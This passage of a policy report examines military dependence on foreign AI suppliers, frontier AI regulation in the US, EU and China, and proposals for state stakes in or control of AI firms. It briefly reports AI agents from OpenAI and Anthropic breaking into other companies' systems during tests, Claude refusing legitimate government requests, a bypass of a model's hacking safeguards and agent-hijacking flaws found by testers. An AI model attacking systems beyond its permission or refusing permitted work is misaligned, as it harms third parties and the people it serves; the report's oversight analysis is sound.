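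Agreement is hard to reach even within Europe. France sought European funding for Arcadia, a command-and-control programme involving Mistral and the arms makers Thales and Safran. La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026) reports that the bid failed because the project seemed "too typically French", even though the shortlisted bidders included around ten manufacturers from several countries. The rejection may not be final, but it illustrates the basic problem that each government wants shared money to support its own companies. France would have gained the most from this project.

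A country can also trade something its partners need. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* recommends that states specialise in part of the supply chain, align with one of the two leaders, share sovereignty with other countries, or hedge by using several suppliers. For specialisation, it suggests exchanging a country's special capabilities for guaranteed long-term access to frontier models or compute. The Netherlands could realistically do this because chip manufacturers depend on ASML's machines, but few other states have anything as valuable to offer. A company's guarantee is also of limited use if its government can order it to stop supplying.

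### How a foreign supplier can cut off or weaken a system

A military AI system depends on several layers of technology, and a foreign company or its government can interfere with each layer in a different way.

| Layer | How supply can fail | What the buyer still has |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | The exporting state refuses or delays new deliveries | The chips it has already installed |
| Cloud | The provider closes an account or slows the service, or an enemy destroys the building | Copies on its own machines |
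| Model | The developer blocks requests, substitutes a weaker version or withholds the next one | Any copy on its own machines |
| Updates and support | The supplier stops fixing faults and adapting the software | The current version, which gradually becomes less useful |
| Law | A court or ministry orders the supplier to hand over data or end the service | Data and software that the supplier cannot reach |

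Losing a cloud service can stop an operation within seconds, while losing access to new chips may have little effect for a year or more. That delay gives a government time to negotiate or find another supplier.

The most famous case of a company's refusal concerns Starlink. Gupta writes that in 2022 Ukrainian sea drones on their way to attack Russian warships in Crimea lost their connection and washed ashore because SpaceX's founder, Elon Musk, had decided not to activate the service there. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, first wrote that Musk had ordered engineers to switch the coverage off. In September 2023 he corrected this, saying that the coverage had never been active near Crimea and that Musk had refused a Ukrainian request to extend it. By either account, Musk, a private citizen, decided whether Ukraine's attack could go ahead, and Ukraine could not compel him to help.

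Governments have used such dependence more directly. According to Bego, the Trump administration wanted Ukraine to sign an agreement on access to its minerals, so in early 2025 it threatened to cut Ukraine off from Starlink and briefly had the American company Maxar disable Ukraine's access to satellite images. This is stronger evidence of the danger to foreign customers than the Crimean case, because a government used commercial services to pressure a partner at war.

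Supply can also fail for customers who are not part of the dispute. During the war with Iran in 2026, the satellite company Planet Labs announced that, at the White House's request, it would withhold images of Iran and the surrounding area indefinitely, releasing them only case by case, for example for urgent needs. Even excellent software for finding vehicles in satellite images is of little use to an army without recent images, but lists of AI components often leave out this data.

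India depends on France to modify its Rafale fighters. Gupta reports that France withheld the source code for the aircraft's radar, mission computer and electronic warfare equipment, so India needs French permission for any substantial change, including adding its own weapons. India can still fly the aircraft, but it cannot adapt them quickly to a new threat, and the war in Ukraine has shown how often military software needs such changes. Buying from suppliers outside the United States and China can therefore also create dependence, and countries that buy from Mistral or Helsing may find themselves in the same position towards France or Germany.

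In 2026, Iranian drones hit Amazon Web Services data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, in what Gupta calls the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure. Iran also named 18 technology companies as legitimate targets, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google. Customers of these companies can lose service because of a war they are not fighting. Local ownership would not have prevented the damage in the Gulf. Using a national cloud provider would remove one reason for Iran to attack, but a data centre that serves an armed force is an attractive target whoever owns it. Keeping copies of data and software in several distant places offers better protection.

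Gupta also warns of a "soft kill switch", in which a supplier secretly slows its service, makes a model less accurate or provides an older version. The customer might not be able to prove it. Gupta gives no example of a company doing this to an armed force, and her illustration, a targeting delay of 200 milliseconds, is weak. In software like Maven, where a person reads a list of options and chooses one, nobody would notice such a delay. It could matter in the last moments of a drone's flight, but that software runs on the drone, where a cloud provider cannot slow it. A loss of accuracy is a more serious concern. A buyer could detect large changes by giving the model the same test questions every day and recording the results, but small changes would be hard to tell from ordinary variation.

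The American CLOUD Act lets US authorities compel American companies to produce data they store anywhere in the world. The law matters most to a ministry that keeps its files in an American company's cloud, and least to one that runs American software on its own isolated machines. The United States can also use sanctions. Bego notes that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court reportedly lost access to email and other cloud services in 2025 after the United States imposed sanctions.

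European governments have begun to respond to their dependence on American technology. Several governments worry that the United States could disable their F-35 fighters by ending software support and maintenance. The Dutch defence ministry announced in April 2026 that it would build its own cloud for classified data. But three American companies hold about 70% of Europe's cloud market, and Bego thinks some military dependencies could take more than a decade to replace.

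Better contracts would give states that rely on foreign suppliers some protection. Gupta proposes that suppliers promise not to withdraw a service during a war and disclose any important change to a model. Google and Amazon reportedly promised Israel that they would not withdraw service under Project Nimbus. Such a promise protects a customer if a company changes its mind, but probably not if the company's government orders it to stop. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic could at least challenge its own government in an American court, whereas a foreign defence ministry would have much less chance of doing so.

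### Whether sovereign AI is an illusion

Gupta argues that national AI programmes mostly put local software on foreign hardware. She reports that 90% of India's AI computing runs on American servers, using chips made in Taiwan and models developed in Silicon Valley. South Korea controls its national model but not the supply of chips the model runs on. Winter-Levy and Leicht similarly warn of "technological vassalage", in which most countries depend on one of the two leading states for a technology their economies and armed forces need.

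Bego is more hopeful, arguing in her Chatham House paper that high defence spending could let smaller and middle powers catch up. Silicon Valley grew on military contracts during the Cold War. Defence ministries can be reliable first customers for young companies. These companies attract skilled people and investors to the same place, and some of the technology they develop may later have civilian uses. Israel and South Korea have followed a similar path.

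Gupta and Bego disagree less than it seems, because Bego also thinks that no country except possibly China can become fully self-sufficient. Gupta is right that no middle power can make the most advanced chips by itself, and a programme that consists largely of buying Nvidia processors does not change that. But her standard for sovereignty is too strict. She says that the United States and China own their technology, but American companies also depend on chips from Taiwan and machines from the Netherlands, so the United States would not be sovereign either if that required control of every part. A state's bargaining power depends on whether its suppliers need something in return, and by that measure the Netherlands is in a much better position than India.

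On cloud services, Gupta's warning applies fully to an armed force that rents space on American servers, but much less to one with its own data centre, such as France with GenIAl, which could keep running its present models through a long dispute with Washington. India's 38,000 processors provide only about 0.2% of the world's AI computing power, even if each one is as good as an H100. That is far too little to compete at the frontier, but it should be enough to adapt open-weight models and run them for military users.

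Gupta's case is weakest for models that a state holds on its own machines. She fears that a provider could change a model's parameters overnight, but the provider cannot change a copy on a closed government network. Without updates, a copy that translates intercepted messages will probably stay useful for years, but one that defends networks against the newest attack software may not.

Bego's argument works best for applications such as drone guidance, electronic warfare and software for commanders. Companies like Helsing can compete in these areas with modest computing power and close contact with soldiers. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, also think that middle powers can compete in adapting frontier AI, and might even lead, though they mean governments and economies in general. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* discusses how such countries should approach imports of American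 AI. A state can import a model and still make its own decisions about data, testing and use if it keeps the engineers who could replace the model.

Defence spending is much less likely to bring middle powers to the AI frontier. During the Cold War the American military was a dominant customer for early computer chips, but today civilian markets are far larger. The European Union's members spent about €381 billion on defence in 2025, nearly double what they spent a decade earlier. Large American technology companies invested more than $300 billion in data centres and other infrastructure that year. The European total also covered soldiers, ships, aircraft and ammunition, and only a small part of it went to AI.

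## How governments regulate frontier AI firms

A state that cannot build a frontier model can still set conditions for selling one on its territory. The European Union can fine American developers, and California and New York have written rules for companies with customers all over the world. Depending on the rules, a company may have to give officials early access to a model, report facts about it, or let in an outside auditor. In a few places, it needs permission before offering the model to the public. Legislators designed nearly all of these rules for civilian products.

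### Testing before release

The UK AI Security Institute, part of the British technology ministry, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or helping to make biological weapons, and looks for ways around their safeguards. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. Neither can require a company to submit a model for testing. Companies grant access voluntarily, and after the testers report their findings, the company decides what to change and whether to release the model.

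Voluntary testing has produced useful results. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two new weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could use them to take over a session in about half of attempts, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. But OpenAI had good commercial reasons to fix them. The voluntary system would face a harder test if CAISI found a reason not to release a profitable model at all.

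A foreign government can also limit a regulator's access to models. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until it had made sure American systems were secure, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Britain has no law that gives its institute a right to see models, so it could only ask the companies and Washington to reconsider.

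The United States used to require developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety tests to the government, under President Biden's 2023 order on AI. Trump revoked that order on his first day in office. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes how he revived the idea 17 months later in a voluntary form. Under his order of 2 June 2026, a developer can give the government up to 30 days of access to a "covered frontier model" before other trusted partners receive it. A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

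The Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon, acting through the National Security Agency, use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as covered, according to the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Secrecy is reasonable because the test may contain real methods of attack, but it prevents outsiders from judging how demanding the test is. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House finished a framework for the reviews in August but had not published it by 10 September.

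A company can legally refuse a review. The law firm Alston & Bird notes in *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* that the order expressly disclaims any power to create a licensing or preclearance requirement. However, TechTarget expects that participation may be an unofficial requirement for businesses with government contracts.

### Duties to publish and report

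California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, was the first American state law written for frontier developers. Its main duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents. The attorney general can sue a company that fails to do so.

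New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern and adds an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers. The EU AI Act is broader because it covers every general-purpose model on the European market, and it imposes extra duties for the most powerful.

| Law | In effect | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
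| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, powerful general-purpose models | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the EU's voluntary code | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

A company with yearly sales of $20 billion faces a maximum penalty of $600 million in Europe, compared with $1 million per violation in California. A frontier AI firm could treat the California penalty as a minor cost, though it would probably care more about the publicity from a lawsuit.

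The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. In California, losing control of a model counts as an incident if someone dies or is injured. An AI agent that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone might not qualify, unless it had deceived its developer in a way that showed a greater risk of catastrophe. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and colleagues (2026), argues that how California implements the law will influence AI policy elsewhere.

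Under the EU Act, every developer of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build it into their products, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them against deliberate misuse, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Arab 48 notes that these extra duties still apply when a developer publishes a model's weights, so they can apply to a company like DeepSeek.

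The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, checks compliance. It sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026, about three weeks after it gained the power to enforce these duties. One set concerned security, outside evaluation and post-release monitoring of models, and a second went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler considers them less simple than the title suggests in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission can fine a company for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, and it can examine the model itself if the answers are insufficient.

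During a test in July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and Anthropic also admitted that its models had attacked other companies during tests. By October, Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, had confirmed an inquiry into both companies over these accidents, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

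The companies may answer that the Act covers only models on the market. A Commission official conceded that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but said the Act does apply once a model escapes the test and affects the EU market. That reading protects the victims of such an accident, but the Commission can act on it only after the damage has happened, and may have to defend it in court. As of early December, the Commission had publicly been reported only to have questioned companies and reviewed their answers.

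### Outside audits and the White House Accord

The reliability of a company's own reports depends on its honesty and the quality of its testing. Illinois' SB 315 therefore requires safety audits, which distinguishes it from the other state laws, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). California has also considered who should be allowed to audit. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, proposed that the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and that certification help developers defend themselves in lawsuits. In autumn 2026, the state adopted laws that create a process for validating AI auditors, Crowell & Moring report.

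At the federal level, audits are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. (He has ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) Each company promised internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an independent external auditor, and a board committee that the team and the auditor report to.

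Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" five days later. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the federal personnel office and the Pentagon's Emil Michael. The Force held its first official meeting on 15 October, starting a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle the technology, but did not discuss any new laws or rules there (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its leaders warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing in the published material that gave the Force a role in enforcing the Accord.

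The Accord became more specific on 3 December. After a meeting with the Force, the six companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. Their board committees "will aim" to meet by that date too, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Outsiders will at least be able to check whether the companies do what they agreed to by these dates.

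The Accord still has several weaknesses. The company chooses and pays its auditor, who may hesitate to give a good customer a bad report. A failed audit has no legal consequence, and the Accord does not require the company to publish it. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, said that more powerful models are harder to oversee because it is harder to understand why they act as they do. An auditor with a checklist could confirm that a company has controls without knowing whether those controls would work on the next model. Crowell & Moring add that regular meetings to set common standards could expose the companies to antitrust claims. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

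### Fines, recalls and permission to release

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to inspect general-purpose AI models, restrict access to them and fine their developers, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, Cornelißen (2026) considers the Commission's public mention of a recall over particular incidents to be new.

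A recall would work well against a model kept on its developer's servers. It would do much less against an open-weight model, because the Commission could stop companies from offering the model but could not retrieve copies already downloaded.

The Act's prohibitions carry higher fines. Since 2 December, the Act has banned systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, with penalties of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). National authorities and the AI Office share enforcement of this ban.

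The United States has taken two frontier models off the market without a law written for that purpose. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to suspend foreign nationals' access to two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic then disabled both for all customers, perhaps because it could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones. The government was worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's limits on hacking tasks, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. Customers regained access about three weeks later, on 1 July, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

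The episode shows how quickly a government can act with a power it already has. But because the government improvised, neither Anthropic nor its customers knew beforehand what standard the model had to meet.

In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the Trump administration had begun to dictate which companies could use the newest models. It had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official denied that the government approves releases, according to a republished version of the report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). If the two sources are right, the United States has something close to a licensing system, but with no published criteria and no obvious way to appeal.

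Members of Congress have proposed to put such a system into law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models:

- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and let CAISI limit how fast they increase their models' abilities. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.
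- The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards and would rely on independent organisations to check the companies.

None of the three would override stronger state laws. This is a change from earlier in the year, when a bipartisan draft would have temporarily suspended some state AI laws and the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

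Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. AP reports that he has resisted anything that might hinder the AI industry, so a strict AI law is unlikely to pass soon unless he changes his mind.

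China already requires companies to go through the authorities before they launch many public AI services. Under its 2023 interim measures on generative AI, providers whose services could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file details of their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration. To test a model under a national technical standard, the company must prepare at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers to samples of them must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones.

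Much of the test concerns political content, so a model could pass it and still be good at hacking. Chinese officials can order a provider to correct violations or suspend its service. This gives the Chinese state more control over what a public chatbot says than any Western government has, but Chinese models are not necessarily safer in other respects.

### Where military use falls outside

China's measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. The registration system therefore does not apply when an army unit runs Qwen on a closed network, as Chinese tenders describe.

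Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act explicitly exempts AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, regardless of the type of entity", so the exemption covers private contractors as well as armies. The Act's preamble justifies this on the grounds that national security is the responsibility of the member states and that international law is a better framework for military AI.

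Suppose that a company sells the same language model to three European customers:

1. A hospital uses it to rank emergency patients by urgency. This is a "high-risk" use. Once the rules for such uses take effect, the supplier will have to manage risks, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. The hospital will have to assign trained staff to do so.
2. A police force uses it to assess how reliable a piece of evidence is. This is also high-risk. If the police wanted to predict from a personality profile alone who will commit a crime, the Act would forbid it.
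3. An army uses it to rank targets. The Act imposes no duties on this system, although a mistake could kill far more people than one in the hospital.

Even if the developer sells to the army, the Act still requires it to test the model it sells to civilians and report serious incidents. But the developer may also train a special version for the army that refuses fewer requests. The Act would then barely regulate the version that soldiers use, although lawyers could dispute whether a model made only for the military is exempt, because the exception mentions AI systems and not models.

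The exception depends on how the software is used, so the Act would apply if the army lent its software to the police for an ordinary criminal investigation. This limit may be hard to enforce, because a government can describe much of its surveillance as national security, and courts are usually reluctant to contradict it.

California's SB 53 contains a different exception, which excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. A developer's safety framework therefore does not have to explain how the developer would prevent a catastrophe caused by a lawful military operation. Combined with an all-lawful-purposes clause, this exception leaves the Pentagon's own rules, Congress and the courts as the main checks on such use.

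### The government as customer and regulator

In the United States, some officials both buy AI and oversee the companies that make it. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, is a vice-chair of the Super Intelligence Force and is now due to build the system through which AI companies report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of bypassing a model's safeguards), according to Stan. Four of the Accord's six corporate signatories have agreements to supply the Pentagon's classified networks: SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google and Nvidia.

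This arrangement gives both sides a motive to keep quiet. A company may fear losing a contract if it reports frankly, and an official whose staff rely on a model may not want to delay the next version or publicise the model's faults.

It also has advantages, the first being that the government learns much more about the models than it could from published reports alone. An agency that uses a model every day will notice problems that a short test misses, as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did when Claude refused legitimate requests. The NSA knows methods of attack that a civilian regulator could not easily obtain, so it can set harder tests. Under the July 2025 agreements, the Pentagon also receives forecasts of the risks of future models.

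Close relationships with AI companies can also give a government influence that it lacks by law. The government has persuaded companies to give it early access to models and to accept the Accord's deadlines. OpenAI has proposed a federal framework that includes a "procurement gate", which would enforce safety requirements through government purchasing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the gate, like the audits in the same proposal, depends on preconditions that OpenAI does not state. For example, an agency cannot refuse to buy unsafe models until someone has decided how to measure safety.

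A government that buys AI wants a product that does what it asks, and this can conflict with safety. The Pentagon used its buying power to make suppliers drop restrictions, and even by OpenAI's account it asked for a model that rarely refuses. It may have had good military reasons, but a regulator with no use for the product would have had less reason to ask for this and would have been freer to question it.

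Nvidia's case suggests that companies can also gain influence over the government. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling of chips to China. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department, according to New York Times reporting that Lau and colleagues summarise. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure, and the transfer does not prove that Nvidia obtained a favour. In November 2026, Trump also pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive in a scandal over his relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. This suggests that Trump saw Nvidia as more than a company to regulate.

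The suspension of Fable 5 is evidence against this, since the government acted against Anthropic, a leading developer, within days of the model's release. But the Pentagon had already excluded the company, so the suspension is weak evidence of how Washington would treat a supplier it depends on.

European institutions separate the roles of regulator and customer more clearly. The Commission enforces the AI Act, while national armed forces buy their own software. Governments can still try to protect their companies when they negotiate the law. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy jointly argued for self-regulation of the large models that companies such as Mistral build, but the final Act imposed binding duties. Britain has mixed the roles more openly. Its July 2025 memorandum with OpenAI covers both the use of OpenAI's models in public services and the company's cooperation with the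 AI Security Institute.

The American bills would give the new powers to the Commerce Department, which has less military business with AI companies than the Pentagon does. The SAFE AI Act would also keep some of the benefits of working closely with the companies by stationing evaluators inside them, backed by a legal power to stop a release. Bank supervisors have long worked in a similar way, and some examiners came to adopt the bank's point of view.

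## Proposals to bind governments and AI firms more closely

Regulation leaves frontier models in private hands. Some politicians, researchers and executives propose closer ties between the state and the AI industry, ranging from more military contracts to a government takeover. The table lists six arrangements, roughly in order of how much control they give the state.

| Arrangement | Who decides what to build | Who owns the models | Who pays |
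|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts and secondments (staff on loan) | The company, within the terms of the contract | The company | Investors and customers, including the government |
| Shared security | The company, but officials decide who may work on the models and where | The company | The company and the government |
| Equity stake | The company's board, on which the state may have seats | The company, which the state partly owns | Taxpayers if the state buys its shares, other shareholders if it gets them free |
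| Public-private consortium | Officials and companies together | The consortium or its members, depending on the agreement | Congress and the companies |
| Single state project | The government | The government | Taxpayers |
| Nationalization | The government | The government, which takes over existing companies | Taxpayers, who would normally have to compensate the owners |

This order is approximate, because a government that owns 5% of a company without a board seat may control less than one with a demanding contract. Convergence Analysis, an AI policy research group, argued in 2024 that the US government was more likely to tighten its control of AI companies gradually than to take them over, and called this "soft nationalization". Events have fitted that prediction fairly well. In 2026 the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, excluded the company from military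 work and persuaded developers to give it early access to new models, without owning shares in any of the companies.

### A duty to work for the military

Alexander Karp, Palantir's chief executive, and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska argue in their book *The Technological Republic* (2025) that Silicon Valley has devoted its talent to consumer products and neglected national defence. In a short summary of the book published in April 2026 and quoted by Bego, Palantir wrote that Silicon Valley "owes a moral debt" to the United States and that its engineers have "an affirmative obligation to participate in the defense of the nation".

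History partly supports Karp and Zamiska's argument that technology firms owe a debt to the government, since semiconductors, GPS and the internet all grew out of government contracts. That debt gives firms a reason to help the government, but not to accept every term it wants. Anthropic worked with the Pentagon for about two years while limiting how the military could use Claude. Karp also has a commercial interest in the argument, because his company, Palantir, earns much of its money from governments.

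In June 2025 the US Army recruited executives from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir as officers in a new detachment. OpenAI's contract also lets the company place engineers at military headquarters. The armed forces gain expertise they could not easily hire, but an officer who also works for a supplier may find it hard to judge that supplier's products fairly.

These closer ties began before the current administration. According to Bego, the Defense Innovation Unit was created under President Obama to help technology companies win military funding and test their products quickly, and it has grown under each president since.

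### Protection from spies

Anyone who steals a frontier model's weights gets the result of very expensive training for almost nothing. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. Outsiders cannot easily check this claim, but companies have reason to want help against a foreign intelligence service.

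Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, describes what such help would involve in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). Officials would vet and constantly monitor the main researchers, who would work in secure rooms and have less freedom to leave their jobs. The government would guard the data centres. The company would still own its models, but it would no longer decide alone whom to hire. It could lose top researchers, because many of those in the United States come from China and might fail or refuse the vetting.

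### The Commission's "Manhattan Project"

The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people at all kinds of thinking, and said they would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second standard is much higher, and officials running such a programme would need to know which one to aim for.

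The Commission's plan called for multiyear contracts and funding for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also called for the defence secretary to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the American system for defence orders. Suppliers must fill DX orders before others, so a data centre working on the project could get chips or electrical equipment ahead of civilian customers. The Commission did not propose that the state own the models, so the plan was closer to very large-scale contracting than to the original Manhattan Project.

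All twelve commissioners voted for the report, including Jacob Helberg, who was also an adviser to Karp. Congress has not created the programme. A year after the report, the Commission's first priority was instead a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to ANI's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. Trump compared his Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project when he launched it in November 2025, but it is a Department of Energy programme for using AI in scientific research.

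### Public stakes in AI firms

The US government already owns shares in technology companies. In 2025 it paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of the chip maker Intel and took no board seat, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. It later took stakes in several rare-earth companies and, in May 2026, in quantum computing companies including IBM, as Dolan reports in *Automatic for the people*. By then the Intel stake was worth about $50 billion. Demand for AI chips was booming, so the gain does not show that state ownership improved Intel.

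Around the beginning of June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own half of each of the leading AI companies. The companies would have to transfer the shares to a public fund, according to PYMNTS's *Both Left and Right in Washington Eye Public Equity Stakes*. Sanders also wants board positions, so his plan would give the state influence as well as income. The owners would probably challenge the plan in court as a seizure of property without compensation.

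OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked to meet Sanders that week. He told the senator that he supported public ownership in principle but not a 50% share, according to the Los Angeles Times' *On public ownership in AI, Trump and Bernie Sanders find common ground* (2026). Trump also liked the general idea and said a partnership with the public "would be a beautiful thing", according to Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (2026).

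The administration had by then been talking to OpenAI for more than a year. One possibility was that the company would donate shares to a public wealth fund, according to a CNBC report cited in thewinepress's *Universal Basic Capital*. In July OpenAI was considering giving the government a 5% stake, Chivers (2026) reports in *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake*. A source told Reuters the same month that Anthropic had held no such talks. When TIME asked Trump in the autumn about stakes in the two companies, he said only "I might".

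At OpenAI's November 2026 valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth $62.5 billion, about seven times what the government paid for its Intel shares. A 50% stake would be worth $625 billion. If OpenAI donated the 5% stake, its other shareholders would bear the cost.

Nat Purser, then at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, objects that the government would be both a shareholder and a regulator. If officials considered recalling an unsafe model and expected the recall to cut OpenAI's value by 20%, a government with a 5% stake would stand to lose $12.5 billion on paper. That is a small sum for the US government, but officials who had presented the stake as a success might still hesitate to order the recall. Trump has said that he "should have asked for more" of Intel, which suggests that he pays attention to the value of such holdings.

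Dolan notes other possible drawbacks: state ownership could deter private investors, make decisions about AI more political, and leave taxpayers with losses. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the Intel deal by pointing out that the government was already giving the company money and might as well get something in return. That argument does not apply to a donation from OpenAI. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) replies that critics overlook the civic benefits of public ownership.

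Citizens could also share in AI profits without the state owning shares. Dario Amodei has proposed a universal basic income funded by taxes on AI companies. A tax would give officials no board seats and no shares to protect, although they would still collect more when the companies did well. It therefore suits people who mainly want to share the profits, while those who want the public to influence what the companies build have more reason to prefer Sanders's plan.

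### Aschenbrenner's government project

Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will go far beyond buying shares and will be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thinks officials will not let a start-up control superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. He presents this mainly as a forecast, but he also thinks such a project is the best of several bad options and that starting early would leave more time to prepare.

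He imagines a joint venture between AI companies, cloud providers and the government, in which the companies merge their efforts more or less voluntarily. He thinks the government could instead employ AI researchers directly, but does not expect it to. The companies' relationship with the Pentagon might resemble Boeing's or Lockheed Martin's. Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Once the most dangerous period had passed, the companies could sell civilian products, much as Boeing used its experience with bombers to build the 707 airliner.

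The joint venture would also need a rule for who decides when the partners disagree, for example when the companies want to release a model and the government does not. Aschenbrenner wants a clear government chain of command, so his consortium would in practice be close to a state project, even if private companies owned the computers.

In early December 2026 the companies are still rivals, although six have signed the White House Accord. But Aschenbrenner's forecast covers another two years, and he was right that officials would become much more involved.

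### The argument for a state project

The many reasons Aschenbrenner and others give for a project form one argument. Each premise below is followed by the critics who deny or doubt it.

1. AI much smarter than people could arrive within a few years. Bego doubts this and calls AGI hypothetical and at least several years away.
2. The first state to have it will gain a decisive military advantage. Jeffrey Ding's work on diffusion suggests otherwise, because rivals can keep up when a technology spreads gradually.
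3. China will build or steal it whatever the United States does. Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis and Gideon Futerman of the University of Oxford reply that China would prefer mutual restraint if each side could check on the other.
4. Competing private companies can neither protect such a system from spies nor take enough time to make it safe. Altman and Amodei dispute part of this, since both have backed proposals to slow development so that safety work can keep up.
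5. Regulation, contracts and help with security would not be enough. Supporters of those measures disagree.
6. A government project would be competent and would remain under democratic control. People who fear concentrated power deny this, and so do critics who think the government already depends too much on a few suppliers.
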